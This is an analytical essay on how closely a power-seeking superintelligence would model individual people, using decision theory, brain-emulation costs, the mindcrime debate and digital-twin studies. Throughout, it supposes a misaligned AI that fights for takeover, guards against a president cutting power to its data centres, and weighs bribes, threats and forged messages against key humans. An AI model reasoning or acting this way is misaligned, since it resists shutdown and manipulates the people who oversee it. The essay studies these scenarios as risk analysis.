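# How much detail a superintelligence would put into its models of particular people

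## The question and the ideas behind it

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. If one ever acts in a world that still has people in it, it will need to predict what some of them do and decide how much effort each prediction deserves. Suppose it needs to predict a head of state who may order the army to cut the power to its data centres, and a farmer who is deciding when to harvest wheat. It could predict either of them from a few facts about people in that position, from everything that person has written, or from a simulation of that person's brain. Each method takes more computation than the one before. How much detail should the AI put into its model of each person?

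The natural answer is that detail should follow the stakes, meaning how much the AI's results depend on whether it acts well or badly on the prediction. A wrong guess about the head of state could end the AI's plans, while a wrong guess about the wheat would barely affect them. The stakes can also change over time. Writers on AI risk worry about takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their makers did not intend) seize effectively all power from humans. A few humans can still stop a takeover before it succeeds. Afterwards nobody can, and the former head of state matters to the AI about as much as the farmer does. So one would expect an AI to model a few people very closely while it is fighting for power, and hardly anyone closely once it has won.

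The amount of detail matters beyond forecasting because a detailed enough model of a person might itself be conscious. In that case, an AI could harm a conscious being merely by working out what a person will do, and the number of such models and their level of detail become moral questions. No single author seems to have put the whole argument together. Several of its parts have clear sources, but the links between them are inference.

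### Levels of detail

A model of a person can be any internal representation that an AI uses to predict one particular human, from a two-line profile to a complete copy of the brain. It helps to distinguish five levels between those extremes.

The coarsest model is the group average, in which the AI treats the farmer as a typical wheat grower of the region and predicts the typical harvest date. A personal profile adds facts about the individual, such as the size of the farm, the debts and the dates of the last ten harvests. The next level is the digital twin, a language model that receives data about one real person and answers questions as that person would, without copying the person's brain. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, explains that this works because a next-word predictor matches a person's word choices, preferences and opinions better the more of their writing,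 speech and behaviour it has to learn from.

A causal model of the person's reasoning goes further by representing what the person believes and wants, whom they trust, and how these lead to a decision. The AI can then change one element and work out the effect, such as whether a head of state would still give an order if the defence minister resigned. This level is the least well defined of the five. It has no clear boundary with the digital twin, since a capable language model may form something like a causal model internally without being asked to.

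The finest level of detail is brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can reproduce the diarist's style and views convincingly, but the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

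The diary also suggests where extra detail would help. A profile may be enough to predict a decision about a harvest, which is made repeatedly and has a long record. A head of state facing a hostile superintelligence is in an unprecedented situation, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect the diary model to fail in novel situations.

An AI's living opponents are the hardest people for it to emulate. An emulation needs a map of the particular brain at a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres, and the practical methods of making one slice or otherwise destroy the tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a superintelligence probably could not map a living brain without damaging it, because it would have to extract petabytes of information and no known physical channel can safely carry that much. The post also estimates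 that the first human emulation would come at least six months, and more realistically over a year, after human-level AI arrives. The most detailed model an AI could practically build of a sitting president may therefore be a very good causal model inferred from the president's behaviour.

### What it costs to run a brain

The usual yardstick for the finest level of detail is the computing power of one human brain. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001, in print 2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts it at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. This is the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵), multiplied by an assumed 100 signals a second at each. Bostrom also quotes a much lower figure of 10¹⁴, which the roboticist Hans Moravec reached by scaling up from the retina.

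The range of estimates has not narrowed much in a quarter of a century. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much computation a civilisation could command, uses 10¹⁶ and gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The paper treats the number as a reference unit and does not claim that a computer of that size would reproduce a mind.

Reproducing a particular mind seems to take more computation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from a scenario in which each simulated neuron has five electrical compartments, and estimates that running one brain in real time would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, almost all of them for synapses. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, together with other adjustments, reduces this to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. Memory then becomes the limit, because the state of the synapses fills three to five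 petabytes, which requires 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. On those numbers, a cluster of 100,000 chips could hold emulations of two to ten people. They would run at no more than about five times human speed, so the AI would need nearly five hours to simulate a full day of negotiation.

Any of these figures could be badly off. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, because nobody knows how much biology a faithful copy must include. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives three estimates within that range, from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom: 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the detailed electrical behaviour of the cells, and 10²⁵ if the model includes their metabolism.

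Predicting a person may take far less computation than emulating one. In an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. That is hundreds of times less than the reduced figure for an emulation. Carlsmith's estimate is for performance in general, not for imitating a particular person, but the gap shows how much computation shortcuts might save. An AI predicting what the head of state will do on Tuesday has no reason to run an emulation if a smaller calculation gives the same answer.

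The computation needed to simulate people could be negligible or significant to an AI, depending on its circumstances. Bostrom cites an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Simulating all eight billion living people at 10¹⁷ operations per second each would take less than one part in a quadrillion of that. An AI still fighting for control with a few data centres would have far less computation available. In both cases, the relevant quantity is the value of the best other use of the same computation, and decision theory has an exact rule for comparing it with the value of a better prediction.

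### Could a model of a person be a person?

The moral worry rests on the assumption that consciousness depends on the right computation, whatever hardware performs it. Bostrom needs only a weak version, which he describes as widely accepted. In this version, a computer would have experiences if it replicated the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron. If that is right, an accurate brain emulation is conscious, but models at the four coarser levels may or may not be.

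In *Nonperson Predicates*, a 2008 blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI among humans will look for models that predict what people do, say and want, and that explain why they talk about having subjective experience. He compares this to the history of astronomy, where more accurate prediction eventually required simulation. Early astronomers fitted cycles and epicycles to the dots in the sky. Later ones computed, moment by moment, where a simplified Uranus would be, so exactly that they could deduce Neptune from the errors. The most accurate model of a human may likewise be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. If asked whether it was conscious, it would say yes, for much the same reasons as the original. This would matter even if it were not the same person as the original. An AI that tests many hypotheses about people might create enormous numbers of such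 models and end each one when it turned out to be wrong.

The analogy supports the step from accuracy to simulation better than the step from simulation to personhood. A computed Uranus exerts no gravity, though someone who accepts Bostrom's assumption can reply that minds are different because the computation is what matters in a mind. But the computed Uranus also leaves out the planet's weather and interior, since the orbit does not depend on them, and an AI could leave out much of a person too. A digital twin will say that it is conscious if its subject would, and it can do so because people write such sentences, without anything like the subject's brain producing the words. Yudkowsky's argument depends on extreme accuracy forcing the model to produce the right words through similar causes. That is plausible for a person in a wholly new situation, but much less so for a farmer at harvest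 time.

Mindcrime is Bostrom's term for moral harm that an AI does inside its own computations, for example to conscious models of people. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes the strongest claim about when it would happen. With infinite computing power, the best models of humans "would almost certainly involve simulating many possible versions of them." The idealised case is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that runs a vast number of possible simulations of the world and checks which ones fit the evidence. A real superintelligence would have a lot of computing power, but not infinite, and nobody knows how much it would need before its modelling of people led to mindcrime.

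The Arbital article also gives a good reason to think that an AI that understands people may never need to simulate one exactly. If it is unsure whether a head of state is angry or afraid, it can assign a probability to each and calculate with those. Such a model covers a range of possible people without containing a complete one. The article adds that this does not settle the matter, because the calculation may still resemble a person's thinking closely enough to be conscious, with some parts of the mind left abstract and the rest worked out in full. Yudkowsky had already given a similar answer to people who hoped that abstraction would keep the models unconscious. He said this would be very convenient if true, but asked how anyone would know. Both texts argue that it is dangerous to assume efficient models are not conscious, without giving evidence that they are.

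As Phil Goetz objected in a comment, Arbital switches between "sentient" and "sapient" when describing what is at risk. Mammals are sentient, while sapience is closer to intelligence. A model might therefore be able to suffer without being a person, or reason like a person without feeling anything.

As an obvious fix, another commenter suggested that a sophisticated AI could have preferences about its own thinking and avoid any way of reasoning that humans would object to. That might work for an AI that cares about human objections, but one that has seized power against humans' wishes probably does not. Its models would then stay crude mainly because adding detail takes more resources than the detail is worth.

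### The stakes argument

The closest published text to the full argument is a summary in Arbital, which states that an AI trying to predict or manipulate the humans around it is under pressure to model them "in faithful detail". The full argument, set out below, adds that this pressure varies from person to person and over time.

1. Detail costs computation, and the AI has other uses for the computation.
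2. Up to some point, a more detailed model of a particular person gives better predictions of that person.
3. A better prediction is worth more to the AI when the stakes are higher.
4. An AI that plans well adds detail to a model only while the expected gain exceeds the cost.
5. While power is contested, the stakes are high for a small number of people (adversaries, negotiators, key decision-makers) and low for nearly everyone else.
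6. After a successful takeover no human can affect the outcome, so the stakes are low for everyone.
7. The more detailed a model of a person is, the more likely it is to be conscious.

Premises 1 to 5 imply that the AI would have a few detailed models and many crude ones while the contest lasts. Premise 6 implies that even the detailed models would become crude afterwards. If premise 7 is also true, the risk of mindcrime from prediction is mainly to models of powerful people before the AI has won. The first four premises are ordinary decision theory plus an empirical claim about prediction. The fifth and sixth are inferences about what a takeover would be like. The seventh is a graded version of Yudkowsky's argument.

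Estimates of the computation needed to run a brain bear on premise 1. Researchers can test premise 2 directly by giving a language model more and more data about real individuals and checking its predictions against what those individuals say. Premise 3 depends on the assumption that predicting an opponent better leads to a better result, which researchers can test in games such as poker. A program that plays a strategy safe against any opponent may gain little from knowing who its opponent is. Premise 4 is a mathematical question.

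No takeover has happened, so premises 5 and 6 have only indirect evidence. The nearest substitute for direct evidence is human behaviour, such as how closely people attend to those who control their rewards, and which foreigners a government pays analysts to profile. Premise 7 depends on theories of consciousness, which differ on what a system needs to be conscious.

Premise 6 counts only what a person might do to the AI, but an AI could want detailed models of people for other reasons. None of this evidence would close that gap. *Superintelligence 12* (Grace 2014), part of a series on Bostrom's book about superintelligence, mentions that an AI might simulate people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroy them. The farmer would be as useful for that purpose as the head of state.

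## When a more detailed model is worth its cost

Premise 4, that an AI adds detail only while the expected gain exceeds the cost, rests on the mathematics of the value of information. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) credits the decision theorist Ronald Howard with first quantifying this value, in 1966. Howard asked how much someone should pay to learn a fact before making a decision. The answer is the result they can expect if they learn the fact first, minus the result they can expect if they don't. An oil company should pay nothing for a survey if it will drill in the same place whatever the survey finds.

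In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to thinking. A computation can change which action looks best even though it adds no new facts from outside, as when a chess player finds a flaw in a planned move. As *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) restates their definition, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues to think optimally, minus the cost of all that thinking. Once no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

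The rule for modelling a person follows directly. Let V₀ be the result the AI expects if it acts on its current model. Let V₁ be the result it expects if it first refines the model and then acts on whatever the refined model predicts. If refining takes C operations and each operation has a price λ, then refining leaves the AI with V₁ − λC and acting at once leaves it with V₀. It should therefore refine only if

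V₁ − V₀ > λC.

Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, makes the same comparison for any algorithm that uses computation before returning an answer. Tuisov proves that the left-hand side is never negative, because an agent can always ignore the result of the computation and act as it would have without it. So extra detail can be a waste only because of the computation it uses.

The price of compute, λ, is the value of the best other use of the same computation. It is high for an AI short of hardware, which might have to choose between emulating one general and searching for flaws in the army's communications. Doyle's *A Reasoning Economy for Planning and Replanning* used an artificial market to set such prices in military planning, where computation is scarce, like fuel and aircraft.

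Tuisov's comparison covers only computations that matter solely because of the decisions they lead to. It therefore leaves out running a conscious model that suffers, which would be bad in itself to anyone who cared about the suffering. An AI that cared could add the suffering to the right-hand side as another reason not to run the model.

### A negotiator and two offers

To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose an AI can make one final offer to a negotiator who will accept either A or B, but not both. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the negotiator will accept A and a 40% chance that they will accept B. It gains the stakes, S, if the negotiator accepts its offer, and nothing otherwise. Without further modelling, the AI offers A and expects to gain 0.6S.

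Suppose the AI can now build a model that predicts whether the negotiator wants A or B, and that the model is equally accurate in either case. If the model predicts A, the AI offers A, as it would have done without the model. Only a prediction of B could change the offer, and the table shows when the AI should switch to B.

| Accuracy of the model | Chance that it predicts B correctly | Chance that it predicts B by mistake | Best offer after a prediction of B | Value of the model |
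|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 22% | 27% | A | 0 |
| 60% | 24% | 24% | either | 0 |
| 70% | 28% | 18% | B | 0.1S |
| 80% | 32% | 12% | B | 0.2S |
| 100% | 40% | 0% | B | 0.4S |

When the 55% model predicts B, it is wrong more often than right, because B was the less likely answer to begin with. The AI should therefore offer A whatever the model predicts, so the model is worth nothing. If the AI follows a 70% model, it guesses right 70% of the time and expects 0.7S, which is 0.1S more than without the model. In general, a model with accuracy q is worth (q − 0.6)S if q is above 0.6, and zero otherwise.

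The value of every useful model in the table is proportional to the stakes, S. Suppose that improving a model from 70% to 80% accuracy takes resources worth 5 units. The improvement is worth 0.1S, so the AI should make it if S is more than 50. It would make the improvement for a head of state whose answer is worth 10,000 units but not for a farmer whose answer is worth 1. Even a perfect emulation of the negotiator's brain adds only 0.4S, so the AI should not run one that takes resources worth more than that.

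High stakes alone don't justify a more detailed model. If the AI were 95% sure that the negotiator wanted A, no model with an accuracy below 95% would change its offer, and a perfect one would add only 0.05S. An important but predictable person therefore warrants little extra detail. This qualifies premise 5, under which adversaries and decision-makers are singled out for their power to affect the outcome. The AI must also be unsure what they will do, and the answer must affect what it does next.

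A safe alternative lowers the value of prediction too. Suppose the AI can also make an offer C, which the negotiator would certainly accept but which is worth only 0.8S to the AI. When the 70% model predicts A, the chance that the negotiator wants A is 78%, so offering A is worth 0.78S and the AI does better with C. The 70% model is now worth nothing, and the 80% model is worth about 0.03S, down from 0.2S. A powerful AI might have many options like C, such as a backup power supply that means it doesn't need to know whether the president will cut off the main one.

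The facts that most reduce an AI's uncertainty about someone are also not always the most useful ones. Tuisov proves this with a choice between two facts, which we can illustrate with the negotiator. Suppose the negotiator is equally likely to prefer meeting in the morning or the afternoon, and there is a 10% chance that they plan to walk out. A wrong guess about the walkout does a hundred times as much harm as a wrong guess about the meeting. Learning the preferred meeting time resolves a full bit of uncertainty, while learning whether they plan to walk out resolves less than half a bit. An AI that only tried to reduce its uncertainty would therefore choose to learn the meeting time, even though knowing about the walkout is twenty times as valuable.

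Tuisov shows that the value of a computation equals the information it yields if the AI's task is prediction itself and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. An AI that wanted to understand humans for its own sake would be in roughly this position, so any information about the farmer would have some value to it.

### How steeply detail should rise with the stakes

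The rule gives the stopping point, but how much more computation a person with higher stakes deserves depends on how quickly the returns diminish. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) works through a case in which an answer improves quickly at first and then levels off. After t seconds the answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the speed of improvement, and each second of delay subtracts c. The agent should stop when another moment of thinking would add only as much value as the delay subtracts, which happens at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, it should think for 9.16 seconds. If c doubles to 0.08, it should think for only 2.23 seconds, and thinking is barely worthwhile.

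Horvitz and Breese vary the cost of delay and keep the stakes fixed, but only the ratio of the two affects the stopping time, so halving the stakes has the same effect as doubling the cost. In their example, thinking time falls by three quarters when the stakes halve, and to zero when the stakes drop to 40% of their original level. This fits the stakes argument well, since it implies that people below some cut-off get no individual modelling.

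Above the cut-off, each tenfold rise in the stakes adds only 23 seconds of thinking time, so a person who matters a million times more than another gets a couple of extra minutes. Horvitz and Breese also consider a curve that levels off more gradually, on which an answer is worth 1 − 1/(ktᵃ) after thinking time t. If a = 1, thinking time grows with the square root of the stakes, so stakes a million times higher justify a thousand times the computation. Whether an AI would build emulations of its most important opponents, or only somewhat better profiles, depends heavily on which curve describes how predictions of people improve with more computation.

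### Why one step at a time is not enough

An agent could apply the rule by asking, before each computation, whether that computation would be worth running if it were the last one. This is simple, but it can make the agent stop too early. Suppose the AI cannot get a 70% model of the negotiator in one go, but can take repeated independent readings that are each right 55% of the time. One or two readings never change the offer. If three readings all point to B, however, B becomes the better guess, and the option of switching in that case is worth about 0.012S. If each reading takes computation worth 0.003S, taking three is worthwhile, because together they use only 0.009S. An agent that considered the readings one at a time would value the first at zero and never start.

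The same problem occurs in search algorithms. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, point out that in game-tree search, the result of a single simulated game often cannot change which move looks best. The simulation's one-step value is then exactly zero, even when several simulations would be worth running. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that whenever the one-step rule recommends more thinking, the ideal policy does too, so an agent using the rule can stop too soon but will not continue when it should stop.

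Callaway and colleagues measured how much an agent loses by looking only one step ahead. In their test, the agent had to predict one of two outcomes and could first gather up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. They trained a policy that estimates the value of thinking from the one-step value and the value of perfect information, since the true value must lie between them. Wherever the ideal policy gathered more than one piece of evidence, the trained policy did 7% to 36% better than the one-step rule. The trained policy was never more than about 5% worse than the ideal. The one-step rule works well only when each computation helps less than the one before.

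Modelling a person in detail probably doesn't meet that condition. Half of a brain map may be useless for prediction, so an AI that judged each slice of the map separately would never begin an emulation. An AI that planned further ahead would compare the whole project with its final benefit. The readings in the negotiator example are also more useful than real ones would be, because they are independent. An AI that queries the same flawed model of the negotiator a hundred times will mostly get the same mistake.

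Detail can also be valuable for what it makes possible later. In an example from Sezener and Dayan, a player chooses between a room with two boxes of money and a room with five, then keeps the contents of one box. The rooms are equally good if the player has to pick a box blindly, but the room with five is better if the player can look inside the boxes after entering. Similarly, if an AI does not yet know what it will need to ask about a head of state, a causal model that can answer many questions may be worth building even though no single question justifies it.

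### The cost of deciding how much to think

Deciding how much to compute also takes computation, and so does deciding how much effort to put into that decision. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that choosing which deliberation to perform is computationally hard in three basic settings that most real systems would face. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that an agent that planned its own thinking perfectly would often do worse than one that did not plan it at all, because the planning would take more computation than it saved.

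This rules out following the rule exactly, but not following it roughly. Sezener adds that planning one's thinking to some extent can work better than either not planning it or planning it fully. He compares this to training a neural network, where the most precise method of adjusting the network takes so long per step that a faster, noisier method often works better. Horvitz and Breese address the objection by including the time the analysis takes in their calculation. In their example, it takes a hundredth of a second to work out when to stop thinking, and the thinking lasts about nine seconds. Callaway and colleagues train their policy in advance, and report that its benefits still outweighed its overhead in a simulated tornado emergency.

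A superintelligence could screen people with similarly little effort. It might keep a short profile of everyone and look more closely only at people who command troops, run power grids or guard data centres. It would sometimes miss somebody important, such as an obscure technician with the right password. The objection therefore shows that it would model some people in too much detail and others in too little. The predicted pattern would still broadly hold, because a crude estimate is enough to tell a head of state from a farmer when their stakes differ by a factor of thousands.

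People manage something like this without mathematics. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), participants looked for treasure on a grid where some chests sat behind barriers. They needed an amulet to pass a barrier, but didn't know which of several wizards had it. At each step they could move, or stand still and watch a computer-controlled character who usually knew which wizard it was. Watching took time, and it helped only if they could work out what the character was trying to reach.

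Ying and colleagues compared the participants with a program that watches only when the expected cost of watching and then acting is lower than the cost of acting at once. Its predicted watching times correlated with the participants' at 0.90 to 0.95 across four experiments. A version that reasoned about the character's goals but ignored the cost of watching did much worse and watched for too long. When a wizard was close by, people hardly watched. The participants were learning about the map through somebody else rather than predicting an opponent. The experiments support the part of the rule about cost, but they don't test the part about stakes because the size of the prize never varied.

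Conflict is closer to the case of takeover. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) asks when an agent in a conflict should reason about an opponent's beliefs and intentions at all. The answer depends partly on how complex the conflict is, which includes its stakes, and on how much the two sides' information differs. If both sides know the same things, there is nothing to work out about the other's mind. If the conflict has a mathematical solution, the agent may be able to use that instead. Gurney's model is theoretical, but it was motivated partly by a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme built AI coaches that could reason about the minds of search-and-rescue teams, but this ability turned out to be largely redundant because the teams could do the tasks well without much social interaction.

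### What a model can leave out

Besides deciding how much computation to use, the AI has to decide what to use it for. The most relevant answer comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. These agents often plan with a model of their environment, which predicts the reward and the next situation that follow from each action. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that such a model needs to match the world only in what affects planning.

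Their definition uses the calculation at the centre of most planning methods, the Bellman update. It takes a way of acting, π, and a function v that scores how good each situation is, and computes a new score for situation s:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

Here A is the action that π chooses, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over possible outcomes. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of ways of acting and scoring functions if this calculation gives the same results with both. The agent can then use the simpler model without doing any worse.

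For the choice between offers A and B, a note that correctly records "accepts only B" is value equivalent to a perfect copy of the negotiator's brain. The copy also contains the negotiator's childhood memories and taste in music, but the AI would make the same offer with either. Grimm and colleagues also prove that, when a model's capacity is limited, the model that best predicts events in general may fail to support correct planning, even when another model of the same size would support it perfectly. This suggests that a digital twin, which learns to imitate everything a person might write, could be a poor way to predict one decision.

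The same paper contains a reason to expect more detailed models of important people. As the agent considers more ways of acting and more scoring functions, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only a perfect description of the environment does. An AI in a long struggle with a head of state might consider thousands of plans, such as bribes, threats, forged messages and sudden concessions, each of which depends on a different part of how the person thinks. High stakes could therefore lead the AI to model nearly the whole person, because it would have more plans to evaluate.

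That conclusion largely fails under the test in *Proper Value Equivalence*, a follow-up paper by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021). A model passes if it gives the right long-run value for each way of acting, and it doesn't have to give the right result for every possible scoring function. Many different models pass even when the agent considers every possible way of acting, and an agent that plans perfectly with any of them also acts perfectly in the real environment. The model can be completely wrong about any feature of the world that never affects the agent's rewards. An AI could therefore consider every possible approach to a head of state and still leave out of its model anything that doesn't affect its own rewards.

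Dilip Arumugam has studied agents that cannot represent everything and have to choose what to model, much as people seem to simplify a task when they plan. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) presents an algorithm that aims for a compressed version of the environment instead of the true one. Its performance guarantee takes two forms, one for the simplest model that keeps losses within a chosen limit and one for the best model that fits a given capacity. An AI short of hardware in the middle of a contest would want the best model that fits, while one that had already won could settle for the simplest model that keeps losses small. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) states that such an agent needs fewer bits of information than it would need to identify the true environment, and that it uses its capacity on the parts that planning requires.

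These results concern simple mathematical environments, but a similar idea appears in work on how humans understand each other. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) describes a model of another person's beliefs that someone builds for one occasion, including only what matters then. In its example, Sam looks at a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". To predict what Sam thinks is inside, it is enough to know that she has read the label, whether a friend told her to ignore it, and how far she trusts the friend. In this account, further reasoning about what one person thinks another is thinking stops being worthwhile when the expected gain falls below a threshold set by the effort involved. An AI could similarly predict many of a head of state's decisions from who briefed them and whom they believe.

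High stakes therefore justify accuracy about a particular decision, but not necessarily detail about the whole person. The AI might predict the decision accurately from the negotiator's written instructions, or from a detailed model of only one line of reasoning. This weakens the link between the stakes and mindcrime, since a model can predict one choice very accurately without resembling a mind.

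A detailed model may still be needed, because a small model that gives the right answer may be hard to find. Someone has to work out that the note should read "accepts only B". In an unprecedented situation, where Yudkowsky's argument is strongest, the AI may not know which parts of the person matter until it has worked through how they would think. A detailed simulation might be the only reliable way to get the answer, even though the AI needs only one word of it afterwards.

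## How much personal data improves AI predictions of individuals

Studies of digital twins test premise 2 of the stakes argument, that more detail about a person gives better predictions up to some point. The results support the premise for survey answers, but much less for choices that involve money and other people, which are closer to what an AI would need to predict in a negotiation.

### What a two-hour interview adds

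*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Stanford-led study of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life story, family, work and political views. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The rate at which they gave the same answers both times, called retest agreement, is a benchmark for the AI simulations of them.

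The November 2026 version of the study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model received some personal data about each participant and predicted answers it had not seen. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions and scored the model's predictions on the other 150.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
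| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, gender, race, party and ideology were only about one percentage point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview added nine more points. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the questions and replies, the remaining fifth, about 1,300 words, kept 74% of the interview's advantage over demographics. That fifth still touched on many subjects, so an AI given only the first 24 minutes of the interview might do worse. A bullet-point summary of the whole interview kept 91% of the advantage, which suggests that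 the model's predictions depend more on facts about a person than on how they talk.

Adding a different kind of data helped more than adding more of the same kind. The last four-fifths of the interview added 2.3 points, and survey answers added another 3.4 to the result from the complete interview.

Part of the gain comes from looking up answers in the interview. Claude read the transcripts of 200 participants and judged that the participants had stated the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and implied it for another 31%. For instance, someone who has been on disability for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. On the remaining questions, the twins still beat predictions from demographics by 5 points, so an interview helps even with matters the person never discussed. That smaller gain is probably the better guide to how well an AI could predict what a head of state would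 do in a situation nobody has faced before.

Four of the authors have since co-founded companies that simulate people with AI, though the data collection came first.

### Choices for real money

In the economic games, personal data did not help. In one game, participants split $5 with a stranger however they liked. In another, they could send money to a partner, who received three times the amount and chose how much to return. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so their behaviour had some consistency that the twins did not capture.

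The interviews contained little information relevant to the games. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Claude found a basis for guessing in only 5.5% of cases. The model also has a default prediction of how people play. With no personal data, it sent half of its money to the partner. The twins with full data sent 52% on average, while the real participants sent 68%.

The profiles did contain a little useful information. Within each game, the correlation between the twins' choices and the participants' rose from 0.04 with demographics to 0.11 with full data, compared with 0.44 when participants were retested. In a game where players choose whether to cooperate, full data also brought the twins' average cooperation rate down from 98% with demographics to 70%, closer to the participants' 64%. Even with full data, the twins' choices barely predicted which people would cooperate.

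A negotiator weighing an offer is more like a player in these games than like a survey respondent. In the earlier example, the AI starts out 60% sure which offer the negotiator will accept. A model as accurate as the best survey twins (72.8%) would add about 0.13S, but if the negotiator's decision is as hard to predict as a move in the games, the same data might add nothing. But the games' null result may not hold for all personal data. No game paid more than $10, and the interview covered people's lives in general rather than how they bargain. Park and colleagues suggest that records of observed behaviour might work better, and an AI could study how a negotiator acted in past talks.

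An AI also needs to know how its own actions would change what someone does, and the twins exaggerate such effects. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident. The employee's intent affected interest in assigning blame about twice as much among twins with full data as among people. Across the five experiments, the median exaggeration fell from 8.2-fold with demographics to 4.9-fold with full data. Even with full data, an AI that trusted these twins could badly overestimate what a threat or a concession would achieve.

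### Why another study found almost no gain

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The Columbia-led team built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other matters. The same people then took part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation.

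The team scored accuracy by distance:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629 on average. The language model scored 0.734 with no personal data, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.748 with the full profile. The difference between the last two scores is small enough that it could be due to chance.

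A model can score well on this measure by giving everyone a sensible middling answer, so Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the twins' and participants' answers for each outcome. This rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with full profiles, so the extra data helped the model tell people apart, but only a little.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. The Stanford interview and survey cover many of the same topics, while many of the Columbia studies put people in situations unlike anything in their profiles. The Stanford results vary in a similar way. Calculated across participants, as in Peng and colleagues' work, the correlation for interview-based twins is an estimated 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers, but only 0.11 in the games.

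The choice of metrics makes the contrast look even larger. Park and colleagues report a personality correlation of 0.86 with full data, calculated across the five trait scores within each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting high scores on the traits where most people score highly, and demographics alone give 0.73. Across participants, the personality correlation for interview-based twins is 0.56. Peng and colleagues also compared their full profiles with a stronger demographic baseline, which included facts such as income, religion and employment.

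Progress in language models seems to explain less. Peng and colleagues used an earlier model, but the Stanford team has compared two generations on the same people. Moving from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised survey accuracy by about 4 points on average. The gain was almost the same with full data as with demographics alone, so the newer model did not seem to get noticeably more out of personal data. The researchers also simplified the prompt, which may have affected the results.

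Park and colleagues repeated a test on which the Columbia twins had done badly. It compares how often a twin's answers match those of the person it models with how often they match those of the same language model given no personal data. Twins built from demographics matched the generic model 75% of the time and the person only 61%, consistent with the Columbia finding. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73%. This reverses the Columbia finding for survey questions, though the twins' answers to those questions still vary less from person to person than real answers do.

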